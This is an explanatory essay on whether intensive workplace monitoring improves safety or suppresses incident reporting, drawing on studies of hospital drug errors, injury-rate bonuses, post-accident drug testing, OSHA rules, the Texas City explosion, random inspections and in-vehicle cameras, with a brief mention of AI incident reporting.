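# Does intensive monitoring improve safety, or suppress the reporting that safety depends on?

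## What do monitoring and reporting each tell an organisation?

Factories, hospitals, railways and airlines do work that can injure or kill people, so they need to find hazards before someone is hurt. Managers can monitor the work through inspections, cameras, audits and accident counts, and workers can report what went wrong, what nearly went wrong and what seems unsafe. Companies that develop AI can use the same two sources to learn about faults in their products, the behaviour of the AI models they run and the concerns of their staff.

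The dispute is about how monitoring affects reporting. The case for close monitoring is that people report only some of their mistakes. They forget mistakes, play them down, and often never notice them. A nurse who has unknowingly hung the wrong bag of fluid does not know there is anything to report. An organisation that relies on reports learns about problems late, and mostly hears about the ones people do not mind admitting. The case against is that inspectors and cameras miss the reasons for mistakes. Only someone who was there can explain that two labels look alike at night, or that everyone skips a check because the form takes too long. If managers use the information they collect to grade and punish people, that person has a reason to keep quiet, and the organisation loses both the report of the event and the explanation for it.

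Intensive monitoring can improve safety and suppress reporting in the same workplace. The overall effect depends largely on how much of the danger monitoring can't detect, and on how much less people report when they feel watched. These are hard to measure because the most common evidence, the number of recorded incidents, falls both when work gets safer and when people stop reporting.

### Incidents, near misses and three kinds of monitoring

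An incident is an event that caused harm or could have caused it. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025) make the same distinction in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which reviews reporting schemes in nine American industries. In one hospital study they cite, 82 per cent of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every event that hurts someone.

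Those numbers are the main reason near misses matter for learning. Serious accidents are too rare in any one hospital or plant to show a pattern until several people have been harmed. Near misses are common enough to show it earlier, and the people involved can usually still describe what happened. They also have less to fear from describing it, at least in principle, since Wei and Heim find a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. The argument assumes that near misses and disasters share causes. That is plausible for a drug error that a colleague happens to catch, but less so where a disaster would require a further failure that the small events never involve.

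Monitoring means collecting information about people, machines or results without relying on anyone to volunteer it. Reporting means that a person, a company or an AI model discloses an event that others might not have learned of. In practice people use the word "monitoring" for three activities that depend on candour to very different degrees:

- Watching people, as when a supervisor walks the ward or a camera films a lorry driver. This needs no one to speak up, though people may behave differently under observation.
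- Recording what machines do. An aircraft's flight recorder stores speed, height and control movements whether or not the pilot would like it to.
- Counting results, such as injuries per hundred workers.

Monitoring causes the most confusion when it means counting results, such as injuries. Most injury counts begin when a worker tells a supervisor, so a manager who monitors the injury rate is often counting reports. Injuries that workers don't report are then missing from the rate.

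### One number with two causes

A simple identity governs the subject:

recorded events = events that occurred × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of events that people report. Suppose 100 events occur at a site in a year and staff report 80 of them, a rate of 80 per cent. Management then introduces a bonus for low injury counts. The next year 95 events occur and staff report 38, a rate of 40 per cent. Reported events have fallen by 52.5 per cent, mostly because the reporting rate has halved, while actual events have fallen by only 5 per cent. A board that saw only the reports would conclude that the bonus had cut injuries by about half. Meanwhile, unreported events, which nobody can learn from, have almost tripled, from 20 to 57.

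Reports can also make a site look more dangerous when it has become safer. If events at another site fall from 100 to 80 while the reporting rate rises from 40 to 80 per cent, recorded events rise from 40 to 64. That is a 60 per cent increase in the record, although actual events have fallen by a fifth.

The reporting rate is usually the product of the rates at several steps. A worker tells a supervisor about an event, the supervisor writes it up, and the company passes the report to a regulator. If 80 per cent of events survive each step, the regulator hears of about half. The share lost at the later steps can be larger than that. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, a memorandum by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers a sample of 94 harmful events that hospitals had already captured in their own systems. State rules or those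 of CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, required hospitals to report 15 of these events, and the hospitals reported five.

### How researchers separate danger from silence

Researchers cannot work out two unknowns from one recorded number, so they look for another measurement that does not depend on the same person's willingness to speak. They have three main ways of getting one.

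The simplest is to compare injuries that are hard to hide with minor ones. Economists had long known that recorded workplace accidents fall in recessions, and the obvious explanation was that slack times are safer: people work fewer hours, at a gentler pace, beside fewer novices. Boone and van Ours (2006), in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*, set a different explanation against it. In their model the chance of an accident never changes. A worker who is hurt reports it only if the compensation is worth at least as much as the damage to his standing, because he believes that a firm shedding staff will first dismiss those who have reported accidents. In symbols, he reports when

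γ(α) ≥ V_E − V_A

where α is the severity of the injury, γ(α) the compensation for it, V_E the value to him of the job with a clean record, and V_A its value after a reported accident. High unemployment makes dismissal more costly and so widens the gap on the right. Minor injuries then drop out of the record, while severe ones stay in.

Deaths can help distinguish the two explanations, because no one chooses whether to report them. Deaths should fall in a recession if work becomes safer, but not if people only report fewer accidents. Boone and van Ours tested this on 314 observations from 16 OECD countries, allowing for lasting differences between countries, shocks common to all countries in a given year and each country's own trend. When the unemployment rate rose by 10 per cent (for example, from 5 to 5.5 per cent of the workforce), recorded non-fatal accidents fell by about 3 per cent.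 Fatal accidents fell by 0.3 per cent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Hours worked and employment growth, which are central to the safety explanation, had no detectable effect on either type of accident.

The weak point is that deaths are few and have different causes from lesser injuries. Belgium recorded 115,000 workplace accidents in 1990, of which 106 were fatal. A modest improvement in safety could be undetectable in such small numbers, or could prevent sprained backs without preventing falls from roofs. Later evidence on individual workers strengthens the case. *Recessions Are Bad for Workplace Safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011) used Austrian records that link workers to their firms. It found that workers who expected dismissals reported fewer moderate accidents, and that firms were in fact more likely to dismiss workers who had earlier reported an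 accident.

Researchers can also compare a company's own injury log with records kept for another purpose. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, requires most American firms with at least ten employees to log work injuries that need more than first aid. Many of the same injuries should also appear in the files of workers' compensation, the insurance that covers medical bills and part of lost wages. Galizzi, Miesmaa and colleagues, in *Injured Workers' Underreporting in the Health Care Industry*, compared the two sets of records for a pair of Massachusetts hospitals between 1999 and 2002. The logs held 551 injuries and the insurance files 1,538, although the researchers had expected the logs to hold more because only some injuries lead to a claim. Slips, trips and falls made up 2.9 per cent of the logs and 15.6 per cent of the insurance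 reports, or about 16 falls against 240.

Some of the missing injuries may have needed only first aid, which the log does not cover. But in Massachusetts the employer normally files the claim, so someone at the hospital knew about most of these cases. Much of the gap therefore arose after the worker had reported the injury.

Confidential surveys can reveal injuries that workers never reported at all. Galizzi and colleagues sent questionnaires to staff at one of the hospitals and at two nursing homes. Respondents described 79 serious injuries and said they had reported 63 per cent of them. Since 96 per cent knew that a reporting policy existed, ignorance of the rules was not the problem. The most common reason for not reporting, given in 40 per cent of cases, was that the problem did not seem serious enough, and staff short of time were less likely to report. Almost a third worried that a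 compensation claim could lead to discrimination, a missed promotion or the loss of their job. When staff did report, no one took any action in 34 per cent of cases. Only about a third of the staff answered the first questionnaire, and those in less strained jobs were more likely to answer, so the true share of unreported injuries may well be higher.

Such surveys do not give a general figure for under-reporting. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20 and 91 per cent of workers had not reported an injury or illness. The 20 per cent figure comes from apprentice carpenters who were asked about telling management of any injury they had ever had. The 91 per cent figure is the share of nursing-home staff with low back pain in the past three months who had not claimed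 compensation for it. The range reflects these different questions as much as any difference in candour.

Monitoring would suppress reporting mainly through fear, and Wei and Heim name fear of identification and reprisal as a primary reason why individuals stay silent. But people often do not report for reasons unrelated to fear. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* checked whether hospitals' own systems had captured harm that the inspector general's reviewers had identified among Medicare patients. Where an event was missing, staff often had not regarded it as harm, or said that it was not standard practice to record it. Removing cameras would not lead people to file reports they had withheld because the form was too long or the definition of harm too narrow.

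That investigation also shows that capture rates can easily mislead. TechTarget compares the 49 per cent of events that hospitals missed in the 2025 report with 86 per cent in a 2012 report, and calls the change an improvement. But Health Data Management's *Many Patient Harm Events Unreported* describes the 2012 figure as the share of events that staff had failed to enter in incident reporting systems. The 2025 report counts an event as captured if any surveillance system picked it up, so part of the improvement may come from the broader definition. The 2012 inquiry also found that hospital administrators knew their reporting systems were incomplete but kept relying on them, mainly because they valued staff accounts of the events. Reviewing patients' charts gives a better count of events, but staff accounts are more likely to explain how they happened.

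Most of these checks don't catch near misses. Nobody dies, sees a doctor or files a claim, so there is no outside record to compare with the reports, and a survey must rely on people remembering an event that caused no harm. The reporting rate is therefore hardest to know for the events most useful for early warning.

### Edmondson's hospital wards

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) is the best-known demonstration that a record can mislead, although Amy Edmondson set out to show something else. The paper begins with a patient recovering from heart surgery. An evening nurse noticed a bag of lidocaine, a heart-rhythm drug, hanging in place of heparin, which prevents clots. The patient had arrived more than 24 hours earlier, and at least six professionals had shared responsibility for the care since then. Catching an error is evidently group work, and Edmondson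 wanted to know whether some groups do it better. She expected well-led hospital units with good working relationships to have fewer drug errors.

Edmondson studied eight units, chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators working independently of her looked for drug errors through daily chart reviews, daily visits and confidential written reports from staff. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have, and the units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Edmondson surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied. Another researcher, who had seen neither the survey answers nor the error counts, observed each unit, interviewed its staff and ranked the eight by how openly people discussed mistakes.

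Contrary to her prediction, units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher detected error rates (a correlation of .74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). The correlations for the manager's direction-setting, working relationships and members' ratings of their unit's performance were almost the same, between .74 and .76. Errors that staff intercepted followed the same pattern.

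Edmondson's explanation is that the detected rate reflects both the errors made and the willingness to report them, and that in these wards willingness may have had the larger effect. Several details fit this explanation. Drug harm that involved no human error, which nobody had a reason to hide, showed no link with leadership. Errors found only because someone volunteered them correlated .79 with coaching, compared with .31 for errors that chart review also picked up. The observer's ranking of the units matched the order of their error rates except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient described feeling "on trial" before the manager. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a 2001 article about the research, quotes staff in the open units saying that they trusted colleagues not to make them feel worse after a mistake.

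By the usual approximation, a correlation of .74 among eight units is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .1 to .95. In so small a sample, chance could easily produce a gap as large as the one between .79 and .31. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report, which should show the strongest link if the explanation is right, correlated .55 with the error rate and was not statistically significant. No one counted the errors that actually occurred, and Edmondson acknowledges that "actual errors are confounded inextricably with detected errors". The tenfold spread between units could in theory come entirely from differences in how many errors staff made or entirely from differences in how openly they reported them, and is probably some of each.

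The study therefore gives good reason not to rank wards by recorded errors, but it does not establish that open wards are safer. The Harvard Magazine article suggests that leaders who bring errors to the surface can cut them substantially in the long run, whereas the 1996 paper treats the idea that open units actually make fewer errors as speculation.

Later research partly supports this picture. The survey *The impact of patient safety culture and the leader coaching behaviour* found that, among 256 emergency nurses in 18 Iranian hospitals, those who saw more coaching from their managers were more willing to report errors, although it measured intentions rather than actual reports. Error counts do not consistently follow Edmondson's pattern. The systematic review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute-care hospitals* covers six studies of medication errors,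 four of which linked better safety attitudes to fewer errors. Most of those four relied on nurses' own accounts of how often errors happened, but one used hospital incident records, which could have shown more errors where attitudes were better.

The identity allows both results. A good manager may reduce errors and raise the share that people report, and the number of recorded errors then rises or falls depending on which effect is larger. If errors fall by a fifth, recorded errors still rise if the reporting rate grows by more than a quarter. Wards where staff initially report almost none of their errors have the most room for such a rise, and an increase in recorded errors is most likely to be good news there.

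## Do rewards for low injury counts prevent injuries or hide them?

Many employers reward staff for having few recorded injuries. A worker might get $100 for a year without a reported injury, or a whole shift might get a free lunch. Employers offer these rate-based incentives to encourage care, but a worker can earn one by avoiding injury or by not reporting one. A behaviour-based incentive rewards a safe act, such as pointing out a hazard or wearing protective gear, regardless of the number of injuries.

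Rate-based schemes are the more common kind in American manufacturing. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, drew on a survey of manufacturing sites with more than ten workers. In 2010, an estimated 22 per cent of these sites had a rate-based scheme and 14 per cent had a behaviour-based one, and some had both. At sites with at least 250 workers, the figures were 45 and 40 per cent. Almost three-quarters of the manufacturers with rate-based schemes rewarded workers for having no reported injuries.

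### Why silence can pay better than care

Suppose a worker has a 5 per cent chance of a minor injury each year and could cut it to 4 per cent by taking more care. A $100 bonus for a clean year makes the extra care worth $1, because it raises the chance of getting the bonus by one percentage point. Once the worker is hurt, hiding the injury is worth the full $100. The bonus therefore adds little to people's existing reasons to avoid injury, and gives them a much larger reason to hide one.

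Workers are less likely to hide serious injuries. A broken leg is hard to conceal, and the compensation for it is worth far more than a $100 reward. The temptation is greatest with sprains, small cuts and sore backs, and it grows with the reward. Several experts whom GAO interviewed expected concealment when injuries are minor or easy to hide and rewards are relatively large.

Team bonuses add pressure from colleagues. If 20 workers each get $100 only when none of them reports an injury, a report costs the injured worker $100 and the other 19 a total of $1,900. The others have a reason to talk the injured worker out of reporting, and they will know whom to blame. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013), in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, quote an apprentice who had been told, "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." Once somebody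 does report an injury, an all-or-nothing bonus is lost, so it encourages neither care nor silence until the next period starts.

Managers whose pay depends on the injury count can also lower it by influencing what goes into the log. American employers don't have to log an injury that requires only first aid, so the choice of treatment can determine whether an injury counts. In GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), an earlier report on the accuracy of injury records, one health practitioner described a manager who took an injured worker from clinic to clinic until someone certified that first aid was enough.

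Contractors can lose work over their injury rates. In GAO's 2012 report, nearly a third of the manufacturers that did contract work said clients had asked for these rates before signing. Of those manufacturers, 38 per cent ran rate-based schemes, compared with 13 per cent of those whose clients had not asked. Clients' requests may prompt contractors to adopt the schemes, but larger firms may also be more likely both to be asked and to have a scheme.

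Behaviour-based incentives avoid most of this because nobody loses the reward when someone is injured. Nearly 70 per cent of the manufacturers with such incentives rewarded suggestions for making the workplace safer. However, people can submit trivial suggestions to collect gift cards. These incentives also don't directly encourage injury reporting unless reporting itself earns a reward.

### What studies of the schemes have found

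There is little direct evidence that rate-based rewards discourage workers from reporting injuries, though the argument that they do is persuasive. GAO searched for American research published between 2001 and 2011 and accepted 26 studies of workplace safety as sound. Six evaluated incentive schemes, and only two of those examined injury reporting. One surveyed nurses and found that rate-based schemes had no effect on reporting. The other found no effect from behaviour-based schemes. Both relied on workers' own accounts of their reporting, which may be inaccurate.

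Three of the remaining four studies found that injury rates fell, though none measured how much of the fall came from lower reporting. Two of the three pooled rate-based and behaviour-based schemes, so we can't tell from them which kind worked. The third, a 2002 study by Jimmie Hinze, separated them and found lower injury rates with behaviour-based schemes but no effect from rate-based ones. If rate-based rewards either prevented or hid many injuries, the recorded rate should have fallen, so this result is some evidence against both.

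Lipscomb and colleagues' survey is more informative because they asked about each kind of reward and penalty separately. In 2011 they gave anonymous questionnaires to apprentice carpenters in classrooms around St Louis, southern Illinois and Chicago, and 1,020 apprentices (85 per cent of those approached) completed them. The apprentices described the schemes on their current site and estimated how often people there reported injuries. Fewer than half thought people reported injuries always or most of the time, and 31 per cent answered rarely or never.

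The link with discipline was strong. Where employers punished or threatened injured workers, 24 per cent of apprentices said that people reported injuries always or most of the time, compared with 48 per cent elsewhere. Rewards had the opposite association from the one that critics expect:

| On the current site | Regular reporting, relative to sites without the practice | 95% confidence interval |
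|---|---|---|
| Discipline for being injured | 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.78 |
| Rewards for individuals | 1.23 | 1.04 to 1.46 |
| Rewards for work groups | 1.26 | 1.03 to 1.53 |
| Rewards for supervisors | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.33 |
| Drug test after an injury | 1.14 | 0.99 to 1.30 |

These figures don't show that prizes make people speak up. Sites with prizes were also more likely to coach workers on safety, and they may have been better run in other ways. Apprentices could judge only the injuries they knew about, so a site where people hid injuries well might have looked like one with good reporting. The result for discipline is harder to dismiss, because apprentices on sites with discipline were also about half as likely to feel they could report their own injury without worrying about their job. But only 70 apprentices in the reporting comparison worked on such sites, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

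Other answers in the same survey suggest that some people don't report injuries because of prizes. The researchers asked whether apprentices knew of colleagues who had used private health insurance for a work injury, which keeps the injury out of the compensation system. Of the 150 who knew of such colleagues, 37 per cent gave discipline or lost prizes as a reason, and 31 per cent gave the drug test that follows an injury report. Prizes seem to matter less than job security, since 64 per cent said that employers look badly on people who claim compensation or may lay them off.

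Health practitioners see some of the injuries that never reach an injury log. For its 2009 report, GAO surveyed a random sample of occupational physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Sixty-seven per cent had observed workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury or illness. Fifty-three per cent had felt pressure from company officials to play injuries down, and 47 per cent had felt it from workers. Over a third said that officials or workers had asked them to give inadequate treatment so that an injury would stay out of the log. Under-reporting on that scale would harm injured people directly, as well as limiting what the organisation learns.

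Among practitioners who had felt pressure from workers to play down injuries, 61 per cent knew of an incentive scheme at the worksites they served, compared with 41 per cent of those who had not. This is consistent with bonuses leading workers to hide injuries. But a practitioner asked to play down an injury may well learn about the bonus in the same conversation, which would produce a gap even if bonuses had no effect on how often workers asked.

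Official audits don't settle this question. Inspectors from OSHA, the workplace regulator, checked about 250 employers' injury logs a year, and an analysis of those audits put the logs' accuracy above 90 per cent. But apart from interviews with workers, all the evidence came from the employer. Inspectors interviewed workers in only about half of the audits, and by then the injuries were around two years old and many of the workers had left. These audits can find injuries that a company treated but didn't log, but they have no records to check for injuries that workers never mentioned.

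*Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, a case study of three industrial plants, found that fewer than 5 per cent of the workers surveyed had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, although over 85 per cent had had work-related symptoms and half had persistent problems. Many of those symptoms would not have met the definition of a recordable injury. Concern about incentive schemes was part of the reason for the study, but three plants are too few to separate the effect of a scheme from the effects of other workplace conditions.

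Evidence on incentives is still limited. In 2023 Kyung and colleagues still called for a standard measure of under-reporting and for studies that follow workers over time. They found under-reporting especially common among low-paid workers from racial and ethnic minorities and in workplaces with poor psychosocial conditions. These workers may have the most to lose by reporting an injury, whether or not they are offered a bonus for low injury counts.

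### Drug tests after accidents

The best natural experiment concerns a penalty for reporting. Many employers require a drug test from anyone who reports an accident, and GAO found this policy at 56 per cent of manufacturers. Workers can avoid the test by not reporting, whereas random tests are difficult to avoid. The test therefore gives them a reason not to report, as the prospect of losing a bonus does.

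In *Does Post-Accident Drug Testing Reduce Injuries?*, Morantz and Mas (2008) studied a large American retail chain that introduced post-accident drug tests district by district between late 2004 and early 2006. Anyone who reported a qualifying accident gave a saliva sample in front of a supervisor, and the chain dismissed everyone who tested positive. Since 1990, it had also required workers to report every injury immediately or face discipline. Morantz and Mas compared the 17 districts that introduced the tests with 27 that did not, controlling for hours worked, lasting differences between districts, and changes over time that affected all of them.

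Workers' compensation claims fell by about 12 per cent relative to the comparison districts. To check that this was not chance, the researchers assigned imaginary start dates to randomly chosen districts a thousand times, and fewer than 1 per cent of these trials produced a fall as large. The effect varied with the seriousness of the injury:

- Reports of injuries that needed only first aid fell by about 18 per cent.
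- Claims for medical costs without lost work fell by about 14 per cent.
- Claims for injuries that caused lost work fell by about 6 per cent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

As with accidents in recessions, a fall concentrated in minor injuries suggests concealment, since greater care or less drug use should have reduced serious injuries too. The results for injuries that develop gradually, such as carpal tunnel syndrome, also suggest concealment. When Morantz and Mas included them, the fall in lost-work claims grew from about 6 to about 16 per cent and became statistically significant. Sobriety would do little to prevent an injury caused by months of repeated movement, but a worker can easily hide one. The company's policy exempted these injuries from drug testing, but managers doubted that staff knew this, and the company tested and dismissed at least one worker who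 had reported such an injury.

Some of the fall may still have been real. Extra care might reduce small accidents more than serious ones. The estimate for serious injuries is also imprecise, and it rises to about 15 per cent, on the edge of statistical significance, when the analysis allows for changes shortly before the tests began. Full-time staff responded more strongly than part-timers, but this fits either explanation, because people with more to lose have a stronger reason both to avoid accidents and to hide them. Morantz and Mas attribute only part of the decline to under-reporting and describe their evidence for it as "circumstantial".

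They also point out that unreported hazards can remain in place and hurt someone else. Injured workers may pay for their own treatment, go without it or claim on a family member's health insurance, which can shift costs from the company to others.

### How much the workplace matters

The same bonus or test may have different effects in different workplaces. The psychologist Tahira Probst has studied the role of safety climate, meaning workers' shared sense of how seriously their employer takes safety. In 2008 Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti compared construction companies' OSHA logs with other records of the same companies' injuries. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a survey at a Korean semiconductor company, cites their finding that companies with a poor safety climate had left 81 per cent of eligible injuries out of the logs, compared with 47 per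 cent for companies with a good one.

This gap is large enough to reverse a safety ranking. If two companies each had 100 eligible injuries, the one with the poor climate would log 19 and the one with the good climate 53. The first company would need almost 280 eligible injuries to log 53. A client that awarded contracts to the company with the lowest recorded rate could easily choose the more dangerous one.

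Some accidents also never reach company logs because workers don't report them. In 2010 Probst and Estrada asked employees in several high-risk industries how many accidents they had experienced and how many they had reported. There were more than two unreported accidents for every reported one. Under-reporting was worse where the safety climate was poor or supervisors enforced safety rules inconsistently. Consistent enforcement went with more reporting, whereas Lipscomb and colleagues found that discipline for being injured went with less. These findings are compatible, because a worker who knows that a supervisor corrects everyone for removing a machine guard doesn't have to fear being singled out for getting hurt.

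None of this research isolates the effect of bonuses, and managers may do more harm with deadlines. *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?* (Probst and Graso, 2013) found that workers under heavy production pressure had more accidents and reported fewer of them. Under such pressure, the recorded count could stay level while the work became more dangerous. When asked what affected safety, the carpenters in Lipscomb and colleagues' survey most often named the speed of work. GAO also took the view in 2012 that how employers manage safety influences reporting more than any single scheme does, and that a rate-based bonus may do no damage where people already talk openly about safety.

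### Network Rail and Texas City

These pressures combined at Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure. The rail regulator had noticed that the company and its contractors were reporting few lesser injuries for the number of major ones, the same sign of concealment. The Rail Safety and Standards Board, the industry's safety body, investigated and estimated in a 2011 review that they had failed to report 500 to 600 legally reportable injuries over five years, all serious enough to keep someone off work. The board attributed the underreporting largely to real or perceived pressure, and in some cases to fear. Staff were working to targets for the accident rate, and contractors worried about losing work if their figures were poor.

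The most famous case is the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. Operators restarting a processing unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded. The refinery tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, found that the site's recorded injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history. An independent panel reported in January 2007 that workers had feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions.

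A single case can't establish that the bonuses silenced the workers or that their silence led to the explosion, because nobody knows what would have happened at the refinery without the bonuses. Workers may have feared reprisals because of how managers treated people who complained, regardless of the bonus rules. The fear that the panel described also concerned risky conditions, while the bonuses depended on injuries.

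The case does show that a plant can have a very good injury rate and still be extremely dangerous. This would have been true even if workers had reported every injury, because most entries in an injury log are strains, cuts and falls, and their number is a poor guide to whether a tower might overflow. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The vent stack had released flammable vapour several times in the previous decade without a disaster. Those near misses were a far better warning than the injury rate, but the bonus gave nobody a reason to bring them up.

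An organisation with this problem needs to get people to report more, and it also needs to measure more than injuries. An accurate injury count would help it prevent injuries of the same kind. To prevent an explosion, it would need to track leaks, failed alarms and overfilled tanks. Instruments can record many of these without anyone's cooperation.

### The case for keeping incentives

Some people with direct experience of incentive schemes think they work. In GAO's 2009 survey, 72 per cent of health practitioners said the schemes motivate workers to work safely. More than three-quarters also believed workers sometimes avoid reporting because of them, so many must have held both views. One of the apprentice carpenters wrote that prizes for not getting hurt were the only thing that worked.

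Some of the missing reports may also be false claims. Morantz and Mas mention that drug testing may deter fraudulent claims, though estimates of how common these are vary widely. A fall in false claims would look like under-reporting in the data but would not harm safety. However, it would not easily explain the pressure on practitioners to under-treat people who were really hurt.

Employers can keep the rewards but change what earns them. If they pay for reports of hazards and near misses, a worker who stays silent gives up money. Of the four studies in GAO's review that looked at safety culture and reporting, three found that a good culture made people more likely to report. GAO also thought that requiring workers to report near misses was more likely to help reporting than to harm it. The evidence that behaviour-based rewards reduce injuries is weak and rests mainly on Hinze's comparison,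 but these rewards at least avoid paying people to stay silent.

### What American rules allow

OSHA uses employers' injury figures to decide which sites to inspect, so a company that hides injuries may escape inspection. It may also qualify for the Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt employers with exemplary safety systems and relatively low injury rates from routine inspections. In June 2011 OSHA barred participants in those programmes from using incentives based on injury rates. One regional office estimated that almost 20 per cent of its participants were breaking the policy.

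A 2016 OSHA rule applied to far more employers. It required them to have a reasonable procedure for reporting injuries, and a procedure is not reasonable if it would discourage a reasonable employee from reporting. It also prohibited retaliation against workers who report. In explaining the rule, OSHA warned that an employer could break it by withholding a bonus because someone had reported an injury, or by drug-testing everyone who reported one, whether or not drugs could have played a part. Many employers took this as a ban on incentive schemes based on injury rates and on automatic drug testing.

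OSHA softened that reading in an October 2018 memorandum without changing the text of the rule. It said that most drug testing after accidents is permissible, and that an employer investigating the cause of an accident should test everyone whose conduct could have contributed, not only those who reported injuries. Employers may also withhold a prize after a reported injury if they have taken adequate precautions to ensure that workers feel free to report. If the prize is large, a statement encouraging workers to report may not be enough, and OSHA suggests adding rewards for identifying hazards, training on the right to report, or a way to check how willing workers are to report.

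OSHA has since amended its rules on injury records, in 2019 and 2023, without changing this position. American employers can therefore pay for low injury counts, provided that the payment doesn't discourage people from reporting injuries. That is hard for either the employer or OSHA to show, because the log lists only the injuries that someone was willing to report.

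## Does being watched make people work more safely?

Inspectors, cameras and sensors can observe hazards and behaviour without relying on anyone to report an injury. If close observation makes work much safer, it could be worth having even if it makes people somewhat less candid.

Researchers who study monitoring measure different outcomes, which don't always change together. Some count injuries or crashes, while others count broken rules or measure how much people produce. Very few count reports of errors or near misses, so it is hard to tell how much reporting an organisation loses by watching its staff.

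### Inspections and injuries

The strongest evidence that monitoring prevents injuries comes from California, where the state regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection from 1996 to 2006. Inspectors often go where there has just been an accident or a complaint, and injury rates tend to fall after a bad spell even if nobody inspects. Random selection keeps that fall from being mistaken for an effect of the inspection.

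Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that Cal/OSHA could have chosen but did not. Inspections cut injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of workers' compensation claims by 26 per cent. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period they studied, and they detected no loss of jobs, wages or sales.

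The researchers counted compensation claims instead of entries in employers' injury logs, in case employers or workers had simply recorded fewer injuries. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that inspectors often find gaps in the logs and make employers fill them, so an inspection can raise the logged injury rate even if actual injuries have not increased. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

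Using claims removes that distortion, but workers may still decide not to claim. If they mostly left out minor claims, the average cost of the remaining claims would rise. In California, total costs fell by a larger percentage than the number of claims, so the average claim became roughly 18 per cent cheaper. The estimates of both declines are uncertain, but the pattern is the opposite of the one that followed drug testing at the American retail chain.

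The U.S. Department of Labor's review of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rates the study's causal evidence as moderate because it was not a full randomised trial. The researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw for inspection, so they had to build a comparison group by matching.

A later study by the same team did use random assignment and found a smaller effect. OSHA had chosen which hazardous workplaces to inspect by lottery, and the researchers followed 13,251 of them. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports that selection for inspection cut injuries involving days away from work by 3 per cent over four years. The result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The effect of an actual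 inspection is probably larger, because OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the workplaces it had selected and inspected about a quarter of those it had not selected within the next three years. Inspecting dangerous workplaces therefore probably prevents some injuries, though the reduction may be closer to 3 per cent than to 9.

An inspection differs from constant surveillance because the inspector visits briefly, looks for hazards and can cite the employer for them. Levine suggests that the benefit may come from correcting violations, from information the inspector provides or from greater awareness of safety afterwards. None of these requires anyone to keep watching individual workers.

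### Cameras with coaching

Cameras in vehicles watch individual workers, and they seem to help mainly when supervisors use the recordings to coach drivers. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) covered 315 vehicles at 20 sites run by two American companies, a local delivery firm and an oil and gas servicing firm. When a sensor detected hard braking, swerving or another sudden movement, the system saved the 15 seconds of video before and after it. Trained observers scored the clips for about 60 risky behaviours, such as texting or failing to stop at a stop sign.

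In one period, drivers at the sites with feedback saw only a light that flashed after a harsh manoeuvre. In another, a supervisor also met them in private to go through their clips. The control sites had the same cameras, but their drivers received no individual feedback. Observers found seriously risky driving in the following shares of a random sample of clips:

| Period | Sites with feedback | Control sites |
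|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Warning lights only, before any coaching | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Lights and coaching | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| After feedback ended | 4.8% | 10.6% |

The control figure of 9.8 per cent covers both feedback periods. After allowing for the improvement at the control sites, coaching with lights cut the odds of seriously risky driving by 48 per cent (95% confidence interval 18 to 67 per cent). Lights alone cut them by 14 per cent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The benefit of coaching lasted after the feedback ended, except for seat belts. Drivers wore them more often while supervisors were coaching, but afterwards the difference from the control sites was no longer statistically clear.

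This trial measured risky behaviour but not crashes, because the camera company declined to score collisions for fear of liability. It also did not measure whether drivers reported near misses. The cameras saved video only after a sudden movement, so a driver who learned to brake gently could text without being recorded. The researchers did not know what rewards or penalties followed good and bad driving. They showed that coaching works better than a flashing light, but they did not compare coaching with discipline.

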